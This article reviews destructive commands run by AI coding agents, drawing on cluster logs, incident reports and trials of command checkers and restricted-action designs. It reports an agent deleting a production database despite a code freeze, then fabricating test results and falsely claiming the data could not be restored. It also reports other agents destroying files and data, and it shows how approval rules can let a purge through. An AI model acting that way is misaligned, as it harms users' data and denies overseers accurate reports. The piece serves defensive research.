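
Laboratory detection rates depend on which commands the researchers chose and don't measure how often agents delete things in ordinary work. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, counted deletions on Harvard University's research cluster between 7 July and 1 August 2026.

### Deletions on a shared supercomputer

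Researchers reach the cluster's more than 1,740 computers through login nodes, shared machines where they edit files and submit jobs. On these nodes, Zheng and colleagues ran a program that read the list of running processes five times a second, and they traced each process back through the processes that had started it. They attributed a command to a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, if the chain included one, and to a human if the chain led to an interactive terminal without passing through an agent. They excluded all other commands.

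| Command | Run by | Times | Users | Times per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -f` | Agents | 23,655 | 235 | 100.7 |
| `rm -f` | Humans | 5,458 | 306 | 17.8 |
| Stopping a process | Agents | 5,612 | 140 | 40.1 |
| Stopping a process | Humans | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |
| `git reset --hard` or `git clean -fd` | Agents | 1,726 | 209 | 8.3 |
| `git reset --hard` or `git clean -fd` | Humans | 141 | 31 | 4.5 |

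The command `rm -f` deletes files without asking for confirmation. Agents ran it 4.3 times as often as humans in total and 5.6 times as often per user. Much of this difference may come from agents running more commands overall. They issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, about 21 times the human median of 0.17. `rm -f` could therefore be a smaller share of the agents' commands than of the humans', but the paper doesn't report these shares.

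The counts also don't distinguish deleting a temporary file from deleting the only copy of an experiment's results. Zheng and colleagues call the commands "destructive or cleanup", and a programmer may run `rm -f` many times a day to delete old build files.

The monitoring program probably missed many deletions, because it checked every fifth of a second and deleting a single file usually takes far less time. Zheng and colleagues argue that this works like random sampling in time and shouldn't bias their results. But the comparison between agents and humans is unbiased only if agents' deletions and humans' deletions take about equally long. If agents tend to delete larger batches of files, the program would have caught a larger share of their deletions. The people who use agents are also different from the other users and may do different work.

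A rarer command in the same logs, `rm -rf $VAR/`, is more worrying. `$VAR` is a variable meant to hold a path, and the shell replaces it with that path before running `rm`. If the variable is unset, the shell replaces it with nothing, and the command becomes `rm -rf /`, which targets the whole file system. Zheng and colleagues report that the variable was unset in 3.5% of uses.

Most Linux systems now refuse to delete `/` unless the user overrides the protection. The protection doesn't cover ordinary directories such as `/data`, so `rm -rf $VAR/data` is still dangerous because it becomes `rm -rf /data` when `VAR` is empty or unset. Users of a shared cluster usually lack permission to delete the operating system, but they can delete their own files and often those in their group's shared folders.

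The 3.5% figure is hard to assess. Zheng and colleagues don't give the number of uses, say how many came from agents, or report whether any of them destroyed data. They also don't explain how they detected the unset variables. A process list normally shows `rm` with its final arguments, after the shell has replaced any variable names.

An old record can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the online shop's engineer had set the variable `EXPORT_DIR` to `/data/exports` and pasted `rm -rf $EXPORT_DIR/` into her ticket. The command worked in her terminal, but the variable might not be set in a colleague's, where an exact copy would target `/`. A grounding check would find the command in the ticket and pass it. The shop could guard against this by starting its scripts with `set -u`, which makes the shell stop with an error when a variable is not set.

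### Losses in 2025 and 2026

The logs record how often people and agents ran risky commands, but we need incident reports to learn what damage followed. Of five prominent cases from 2025 and 2026, only the last is known to have been caused in part by retrieved text.

| Case | What ran | Loss | Check in place | Retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Unauthorised commands on a live database | Data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | Written instructions to change nothing | None reported |
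| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | File moves into a folder that didn't exist | All but one of the moved files | None reported | None reported |
| AWS Kiro, December 2025 | Deletion and re-creation of an environment | 13-hour service interruption | Authorisation request, according to Amazon; no second person's approval | None reported |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Deletion of production data during a staging task | Production database and its backups | Unknown | Unknown |
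| Amazon's retail site, March 2026 | Unknown | Disruption to the site; exact share unclear | Unknown | Outdated internal wiki |

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit, a service that builds applications with an AI agent. Fortune (2025) reports that he had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to live systems. The agent deleted his production database anyway. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) adds that Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission. Both accounts rely heavily on Lemkin's own posts.

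The freeze was an instruction to the model, so it worked only if the model followed it. The agent still had permission to delete the data. A read-only database account would have prevented the deletion whatever commands the model issued.

A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI, quotes the agent's reply to Lemkin: "You told me to always ask permission. And I ignored all of it." This confession is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can give a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted. According to the collection's *Incident 1152*, the same agent also fabricated test results and falsely claimed that nobody could restore Lemkin's database, which delayed the recovery.

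The Gemini loss involved much more ordinary commands. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* reports that Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's command-line coding agent to move the files from one of his project folders. The agent tried to create a new folder for them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, this command failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed.

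When a destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can rename the file to the folder's name instead. Each later file gets the same name and replaces the one before it, so only the last file survives. In this case, attempts to undo the moves failed. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) draws on an account that Gupta published on 25 July, so the evidence here is also mainly the user's own report.

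A blocklist would be a poor defence here, because the same moves would have been harmless if the folder had existed. Checking that the folder existed before the first move would have saved the files. The agent erred because it misread the state of the machine, and the reports mention no old record that recommended the moves.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the PocketOS case, an agent working on a staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing, deleted the company's production database and the backups of its storage volume. This disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on the system. Ji and colleagues blame an instruction that did not limit the agent to staging. The confusion between a test system and a live one resembles the shop's purge, but Ji and colleagues don't say whether the agent had read the deletion command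 anywhere. The loss shows why companies need at least one backup that the agent cannot delete.

According to Futurism, Amazon called the Kiro outage at its cloud business an "extremely limited event" that affected one service in parts of China. Amazon also says that Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. If so, the tool had a check, but the engineer using it could also authorise the change.

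The clearest case of harm from an old record is the outage on Amazon's retail site that involved the outdated wiki, although no public account names the command or change. Amazon calls the cause a "user error" and says it was unrelated to AI.

The losses from that incident are uncertain. *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, a post that quotes Business Insider, describes an event on 2 March in which customers saw incorrect delivery times, Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders, and its website produced about 1.6 million errors. An internal review reportedly named Amazon's AI tool Q as a main contributor. This may be the wiki incident, since Amazon says that only one of its recent incidents involved AI tools, but neither account links the two.

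Accounts of Amazon's response also conflict. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that a senior vice president planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site and wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

### Harmless work that checkers stopped

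Losses attract news coverage, but a wrongly blocked command usually just annoys an engineer and adds a line to a log. In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) collected such log entries from seven weeks of his own research. He was using a coding agent to work on fluid flow simulation software, and rules blocked the agent's commands if they matched certain patterns.

Roy searched the session transcripts for the message that appears when the agent's software refuses a command. He removed duplicates but counted each retry of a command separately, which left 64 refusals from June and July 2026. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands together, and the software refused the whole chain although only one part had triggered a rule.

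The rule against destructive commands caused 26 of the 64 refusals. Only ten of the 64 involved a single command, so at least 16 of the 26 involved chains of commands. A typical chain deleted an old build folder with `rm -rf`, prepared a new build and compiled the program. The deletion triggered the rule, so the software refused the other two steps as well. Another 28 refusals came from rules that confined the agent to certain places, such as one directory on a remote machine.

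Deleting a build folder is normally harmless, because the next build recreates it. Roy doesn't say how many of the 26 deletions were of build folders, so the number of false alarms is unknown. He also warns that his counts can't be used to calculate a rate, because they include five deliberate tests of the rules and leave out refusals by the agent's file-reading tools.

Refusing the whole chain can still be the right choice. If the software had skipped the deletion and run the remaining commands, the program would have compiled on top of old files and might have behaved differently. A more helpful refusal would identify the part that triggered the rule, so the agent could ask for approval or submit the other steps separately.

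Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, found a different kind of false alarm in a checker sold by their company, Pheo. The checker mistook text an agent was writing to a file for a command the agent was running. The agent had used a heredoc, a shell notation for putting several lines of text into a file. The text contained a pattern for a dangerous command, so the checker classed the whole action as destructive. The checker made similar errors with comments in code, and Taneja and Weber had not yet fixed the fault.

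This fault could prevent corrections to old records. Suppose the shop asks an agent to add the line "never run `rm -rf /data/exports` on a live host" to a runbook. A checker with the same fault might block the edit because the warning contains the command, leaving the runbook's dangerous instruction uncorrected.

Taneja and Weber found the error during a trial in disposable test environments, so it is weaker evidence about everyday use than Roy's transcripts. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to install 54 skills from a public registry. For the 53 skills where the agent ran any commands, the checker stopped the agent 170 times, or 3.2 times per skill. In 145 of these cases, the command fell into the general class for shell commands.

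They examined 50 randomly chosen holds, which are commands the checker had paused for approval, and judged that it had classed 49 correctly. Most holds were ordinary commands correctly classed as ordinary, so this 98% doesn't measure the checker's precision at finding dangerous commands. The checker classed only one command in the trial as destructive, and that command appears to have been the misread heredoc. If so, the trial's only destructive verdict was a false alarm, but one case is too few to estimate a rate.

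AgentTrust allows commands that match no rule, but Pheo's checker initially holds them for approval, so it would probably stop the shop's `shopctl purge --all` the first time. However, the checker stops requiring approval for a class after a person has approved ten commands in that class on the same resource without a rejection. Ten approvals of harmless commands such as `shopctl status` could then let the purge through. If the checker recognised the purge as destructive, it would always require approval.

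Ten approvals are also little evidence that a class is safe. If a share *ε* of an agent's commands is bad and each command is independent, the chance of seeing *N* good ones in a row is (1 − *ε*)^*N*. To find the highest share that *N* good commands leave plausible at 95% confidence, Taneja and Weber solve

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N=0.05$$

For *N* = 10, the answer is 25.9%, so ten good commands can't rule out that about one in four commands is bad. Ruling out a share above 5% takes 59 good commands in a row. Even then, the evidence covers only commands like those already approved, so 59 uses of `shopctl status` provide no evidence about `shopctl purge`. Taneja and Weber add that the approvals come from when a person reviewed every command, but the company needs to know what will happen after the review stops.

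Human reviewers may also approve commands carelessly. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic treats this as a sign of approval fatigue, the carelessness that He and Yu warn about. The figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may be harmless and deserve approval. The approval rate for dangerous requests would be more useful.

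Misses also appear to be common in the blocklists that people use. *One Goal, Many Commands* surveyed 1,709 lists from GitHub and found that 69.0 to 98.6% did not fully block the operations they targeted.

### Tracing a command back to a record

The Harvard process logs record who ran a deletion and when, but not what the agent had read beforehand, so it's impossible to tell from them whether any of the 23,655 uses of `rm -f` came from downloaded material. Agents had many chances to copy commands. Zheng and colleagues found that 77.2% of agent users fetched something from outside the cluster, often code or software packages, and such downloads commonly include installation guides and scripts with many commands.

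The logs could also miss commands that people copied from an assistant. If an assistant repeats a command from an old ticket and an engineer pastes it into a terminal, the command is counted as human because its process starts from the terminal. Some of the 5,458 human uses of `rm -f` may have come from an assistant's advice. Similarly, anyone counting AI incidents by their official cause would leave out the wiki case, because Amazon described it as a user error.

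Searching command logs for exact matches with old records would probably miss many copies too. In a separate trial by Taneja and Weber, an agent followed the instructions of 39 skills and ran 144 commands. Only two appeared word for word in the instructions. Another 92 performed a type of action from the instructions, but in a different form. The agent often added a check, changed an option or split one step into several.

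The other 50 commands were of a type that appeared in none of the instructions' code blocks. All 50 fell into the checker's general class, so the trial contains no example of an agent turning harmless instructions into a destructive command. It also doesn't show that agents rarely copy commands. If an agent adds a version check before an installation command and runs both as one line, the line no longer matches the instructions, even if the installation command does. A search for copied commands should therefore compare each part of a line separately and allow for different arguments.

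Taneja and Weber's checker also found destructive commands in 0.17% of 66,192 public skills, which gives a rough idea of how often written instructions contain them. It examined only code blocks, and Taneja and Weber counted deleting a build folder as destructive when they reviewed the checker's results. Companies' incident tickets could have a much higher rate, because engineers write them when something has broken and often include the emergency commands they used.

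Incident reports can show that a kind of loss is possible and sometimes which safeguard failed. They can't show how often destructive commands cause losses, because nobody counts the times agents ran similar commands without harm. People are also more likely to publish a dramatic loss than a near miss. The five cases don't show that copying from records is rare, because investigators may not have looked for it or a company may have kept the relevant ticket private.

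Checker logs such as Roy's transcripts contain the commands that the software refused, so they are useful for finding false alarms. They can't be used to find destructive commands that passed unless someone also examines the commands that ran.

To trace copying, a company would have to keep the retrieved passages, the assistant's answer and the command that ran, linked by a shared identifier. If `shopctl purge --all` appeared in all three, it almost certainly came from the retrieved ticket. The model might suggest a familiar command such as `rm -rf` without the ticket, so the company would also need the model's answer to the same question with the ticket removed.

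## Trials of reviewed records and restricted actions

A company that has traced a destructive command to an old ticket can correct the record, restrict its software to a short list of permitted actions, or estimate a command's damage before running it. None of these methods requires listing the dangerous string in advance. Researchers have built versions of all three, but have tested them mostly on poor answers, security alerts and slow services rather than deleted data.

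### Reviewed changes to records

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a support assistant at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, an American supercomputing centre. The assistant uses user guides, vendor manuals and other curated documents to answer questions. When a support ticket contains a reusable lesson, the system drafts a change to the documentation, which the people responsible for those documents must approve. Under this design, the online shop's purge would reach the assistant only if someone had approved a page recommending it.

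No drafted change has yet passed that review, so the trial can't show what reviewers would keep out. It did measure how well the software diagnoses bad answers. For each answer, the software checks whether the retrieved passages contained enough information and, if not, whether the information exists anywhere in the collection. Across 2,174 answers, the share it could not diagnose fell from 41.4% to 14.2% after the developers improved it. The improved software matched 123 of 150 expert labels, up from 108.

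These figures do not measure whether answers contain unsafe commands. The software classes an answer as healthy if the retrieved passages are sufficient and support the answer, and if the collection confirms its claims. An answer that repeated the purge could be classed as healthy if an approved page recommended it.

Jiang and colleagues also examined 2,211 ticket threads and found that 18% of those marked complete were not resolved. A closed ticket is therefore weak evidence that the commands in it worked. In a separate test, 76% of the expected facts missing from the retrieved passages were in the collection. A search may likewise miss a separately written correction, so the shop would have to amend or remove the purge entry itself.

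One experiment used 288 questions to test a change to the assistant's instructions that was meant to reduce unnecessary follow-up questions. With GPT-5.6, the number of answers that asked for clarification fell to 37, from 68 in a repeat run of the old instructions. But the number of answers that should have asked which system the user meant, and didn't, rose from 17 to 24. At the shop, asking that question might prevent a command meant for a test machine from being run on a live one.

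The second trial of reviewed records took place at AWS. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* covers 17 weeks, 232 tickets and a team of eight on-call engineers, with no control group. For the first eight weeks, an agent commented on each new ticket. After that, it also compared its first comment with how engineers had resolved the ticket. It treated any difference as a gap in the runbook and suggested an edit.

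That assumption would cause trouble with the shop's ticket. The engineer ran a purge that no runbook mentioned and the service came back, so the agent would probably suggest adding the purge to a runbook. A reviewer who noticed that the host was a test machine could reject the edit. Reviewers in the trial caught at least one bad suggestion, a step to check a log file that didn't exist.

The runbooks grew from 61,392 to 81,858 words during the trial, and the agent had no procedure for finding obsolete advice. The weekly tables show 28 changes submitted for review in the first phase, before the agent began suggesting edits, and 21 in the second, although the text gives 28 for the whole trial. By the tables' count, engineers submitted 0.36 changes per ticket in the first phase and 0.14 in the second. The team had twice as many tickets in the second phase, and the busiest weeks tended to have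 few changes per ticket. Engineers may therefore have more trouble finding time for documentation than deciding what to write. The paper reports a downward trend in resolution times, but automated alarms took an average of about 4.2 days to resolve in the first phase and 4.7 in the second.

Neither trial counted the unsafe commands in the records or measured how many of them review removed.

### Actions from a fixed menu

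A company can also prevent the model from writing commands and have it choose a typed action from a fixed menu instead. The model fills in details such as the name of a service, then trusted code checks those details and turns the action into a command. The menu is an allowlist of actions rather than command texts.

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built such a system for security teams. In response to an alert, the model can choose to block a network address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a script based on a prepared template. The model supplies only the argument, such as the address to block. A central server checks the argument's format and inserts the argument into a template for the right operating system. Further checks look for dangerous characters and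 limit which programs the command can call.

In a live test with three kinds of simulated attack, the model proposed 41 actions in response to 54 alerts. In 36 cases it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address. Once, it proposed killing a process but took the target from the wrong field of the alert, and Koutidis and colleagues say the format check would have rejected this. The other four proposals were to block an address when the expected response was to disable a user account. These were valid entries on the menu, so the format checks would not have stopped them. The test ran in a mode that required human approval, and none of the 41 actions was carried out.

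The menu also includes deletion. A format check can confirm that `/data/exports/tax.csv` is a valid file path, but not whether the shop still needs the file. The system can't install a patch or restore an earlier configuration unless the company adds those actions to the menu; otherwise, a person has to do them. Proposing an action took 19 to 58 seconds after an alert. A separate layer that screens the model's input and output raised the median time for a model call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds.

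*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow rules about when they may use a permitted action. The menu has five security actions, including isolating a machine and restoring one. Both need approval, and staff must collect evidence before a restoration. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote plans for 200 real incidents from a security team in the financial sector, once with the rules in the prompt and once without. A rule-based program then checked all 800 plans.

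The program removed 466 actions that lacked approval, 431 of them restorations. Including the rules in the prompt did not reliably prevent such violations. The share of plans that broke a rule fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude. Barbieri and colleagues don't establish why. At the shop, an instruction never to suggest the purge without approval could therefore fail too, while a rule in trusted code would apply every time.

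The models only proposed plans and nobody ran them, so the 466 removals are not a count of prevented accidents. Only the approval rules triggered any removals. The released data omits the institution's internal approval logs, so some of the removed actions may have been acceptable. In another setting, the program keeps such actions for an analyst to decide on. This avoids discarding useful steps but would have given analysts 466 decisions to make.

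### The old ticket with four permitted actions

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) uses typed actions to repair slow applications on Kubernetes. A planner, which can be a set of fixed rules or a language model, proposes one of four actions, each with a limit that the planner can't raise. Suppose the shop runs its order service on Kubernetes and adds the old ticket to a model planner's input.

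| Permitted action | Limit | Effect on the shop's full disk |
|---|---|---|
| `scale_out`: add a copy of a service | One copy | Frees no space |
| `resize_cpu`: give a service more processing power | 0.1 of a processor | Frees no space |
| `deschedule_one`: remove one running copy so that Kubernetes replaces it | One copy | Might help if the replacement starts on a machine with free space |
| `rollback_canary`: return to an earlier software version | No added capacity | Helps only if a new version caused the problem |

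If the model copies the old fix and proposes an action called `purge`, the validator rejects it because it isn't one of the four allowed actions. Putting `shopctl purge --all` in another field of the plan won't run it either, because ARBITER makes its changes through the Kubernetes API and has no action that passes text to a shell. For the same reasons, ARBITER can't run `rm -rf`, the shop's `fix-disk` script or any destructive option that developers later add to `shopctl`, even though nobody has listed them.

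Habibi and Leon-Garcia tested the validator with eleven faulty or hostile inputs, and it rejected all of them. One was a request to delete a namespace, the same action recommended in the planted runbook in Patel and colleagues' experiment. The validator also checked 78 recorded model answers and rejected one, which would have added three copies of a service when the limit was one. These results confirm that the code enforces its limits, but they don't measure how often models propose something harmful within those limits.

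ARBITER was useful for faults that the actions on its menu could fix. When the researchers released a faulty version of a service, ARBITER's rule-based planner chose to restore the earlier version in all ten runs and finished in about 80 seconds on average. The standard Kubernetes autoscaler, which can only change the number of copies, ran five copies of the faulty version in one variant of the test and did nothing in the other. In another test, the fault was in a service behind the one that looked slow. Both the rules and Claude Sonnet found the faulty service in all five runs. However, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 4.39 seconds in the median run with Claude, compared with 2.39 seconds with the rules and 3.12 seconds with the autoscaler. The extra model call may account for some of the delay.

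The shop's disk may still be full. The real cause of the old incident was log rotation, so someone would have to write and test a new action that rotates logs. If a developer instead relied on the old ticket and added an action called `reset_database`, the purge would be available again as an approved action.

Automatic recovery is also limited. Before ARBITER adds a copy of a service or changes its processing power, it saves the old settings, and it restores them if the service's containers become less ready to handle requests. It doesn't monitor the other two actions this way. The saved settings contain no customer data, so restoring them couldn't bring back deleted orders. ARBITER requires approval for every plan, but the test software automatically approved all valid plans in the experiments, so they didn't test human review.

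The menu controls only what ARBITER executes. If the shop's assistant also explains the old incident in prose, an engineer can still read the purge command and type it.

### A trial run in a copy of the system

Permitted actions can also do damage. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, which tries each action in a simplified copy of the system before running it. It permits five actions: restarting a service, draining it, shifting its traffic, limiting its requests and restoring an earlier configuration.

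The copy replays five minutes of recent measurements and simulates what happens over the next minute. A service counts as degraded while its slowest requests take over 50% longer than before or its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. GuardedAct then calculates the blast radius, a measure of how far the damage spreads:

$$B(a)=\sum_s w(s)\,p(s\mid a)$$

Here *w*(*s*) is the relative traffic of service *s*, and *p*(*s* | *a*) is the fraction of the simulated time for which action *a* degrades it. The sum covers services up to three steps away in the network of dependencies. A second formula adds the reversibility *r*(*a*), a score between 0 and 1 for how easily someone can undo that type of action:

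$$RC(a)=1-\frac{B(a)}{B_{\max}}\bigl(1-r(a)\bigr)$$

*B*<sub>max</sub> is the largest blast radius among the actions considered for the same incident. GuardedAct runs an action if its score is at least 0.6 and otherwise passes it to a person. A restart has a reversibility of 0.10, so a restart with a blast radius of *B*<sub>max</sub> scores 0.10 and goes to a person.

Restoring a configuration has a reversibility of 0.90, so it always scores at least 0.90. By this formula, the software runs it no matter how much damage the trial predicts. The score also only ranks actions against each other, so it doesn't show whether the best option would be harmful.

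Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault into a test application and repeated each one 100 times. In the table, collateral damage is the share of previously healthy services that degraded after the repair.

| Method | Recovered | Collateral damage | Mean recovery time | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's commands run directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
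| Typed actions only | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

The menu alone cut collateral damage by almost half, but the rate was still 14.2%, so a short list of familiar actions isn't safe in itself. GuardedAct reduced it further, but the simulation added about eight seconds per action, and a person had to decide on 35% of actions. The paper doesn't explain who handled those cases or how they count towards recovery, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the simulation.

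The results for different thresholds are also hard to reconcile. With a threshold of 0.3, GuardedAct passed only 5% of actions to a person and recovered in 94% of trials. Removing the threshold should be only a slightly bigger change, yet it lowered recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points compared with the full system.

Differences between the copy and the live system also weaken the trial. Cai and colleagues note that replayed measurements can't reproduce everything that happens in production and that the map of dependencies may be incomplete. For the shop, the choice of measurements matters even more. The copy uses stand-ins that imitate the services, and the trial records speed, errors and throughput. If the shop added the purge to the menu, the trial might not count the lost orders as damage, because an order service with an empty database could still respond quickly and without errors.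 A trial of destructive commands would need a copy of the data and a check of what remained afterwards.

### Past incidents as evidence of risk

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the consequences of an action from past records. The system can run the action, pass the decision to a person, wait for more evidence or do nothing. Candidate actions can come from runbooks, so past records may supply both the proposed fix and the evidence for judging it.

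To estimate the chance of success, the system finds the eight most similar past incidents and combines the predictions based on them:

$$\hat p(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,g(s,a,e_i)$$

The function *g* uses past incident *e*<sub>*i*</sub> to predict the success of action *a* in the current situation *s*. More similar incidents get a larger weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. Suppose the shop's old ticket gets 70% of the weight and gives a prediction of 0.9 for the purge, while the other incidents together get 30% and give 0.4. The estimate is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

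Restarting a database and clearing a cache might both work 70% of the time, but the restart could affect many more services and be much harder to undo. The system therefore sets separate limits for blast radius, difficulty of reversal, and uncertainty. It learns blast radius from how services behaved in the 60 seconds after past actions, and difficulty of reversal from records of past rollbacks. To gauge uncertainty, it compares five prediction models and treats strong disagreement as a warning.

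The shop's record can mislead this system into both proposing a purge and predicting that it will succeed, because it shows that the service came back after an earlier purge. Nobody tried to restore the made-up orders, so the record contains no failed rollback. The ticket about log rotation came three weeks later, after any 60-second window had closed. The system does consider how critical a service is to the business, so it might ask a person before purging a live machine.

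Dai and colleagues tested the design on an application with 41 services, using records from 1,664 injected faults. A false remediation is an action that fails or makes the incident worse.

| Method | Success | False remediation | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model with no risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Their system without the risk limits | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |
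| Their full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The full system made far fewer false repairs than the runbook, but its false repair rate was still slightly above the 10% limit the researchers set for training. It also sent more than a third of its decisions to a person, and its success rate includes incidents that people resolved.

The past decisions were simulated too. An artificial operator chose actions, a quarter of them at random, and the researchers ran each one in an isolated copy to record the result. Real logs are less complete, because engineers avoid many dangerous actions and sometimes fail to record a bad outcome. The method's limit on harm assumes that the history covers the situations where it will be used. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this in practice.

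### A pattern checker as the last layer

Koutidis and colleagues still use a pattern checker, even though their model can't write commands. After the server has checked the action and its argument, software on the target machine scans the argument for destructive patterns and stops if it finds one. If a developer makes an argument format too loose, this scan may catch the mistake.

People also need to run commands that aren't on any menu of allowed actions, especially during an unfamiliar incident. A pattern checker in an engineer's terminal can still block deletion commands that match its patterns.

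A pattern checker offers little protection against the mistakes a model can still make when it is limited to a menu of permitted actions. When the security model blocked an address instead of disabling an account, the command was well formed and the action was permitted. Without a menu, the checker still misses in-house commands that nobody has added to its list.

The shop could therefore let its pattern checker block commands but never approve them, so a command that matched no pattern would still go on to the next check. For `shopctl purge --all` on a live machine, the next check could be a database account without permission to empty tables, or a colleague who has read the whole ticket.
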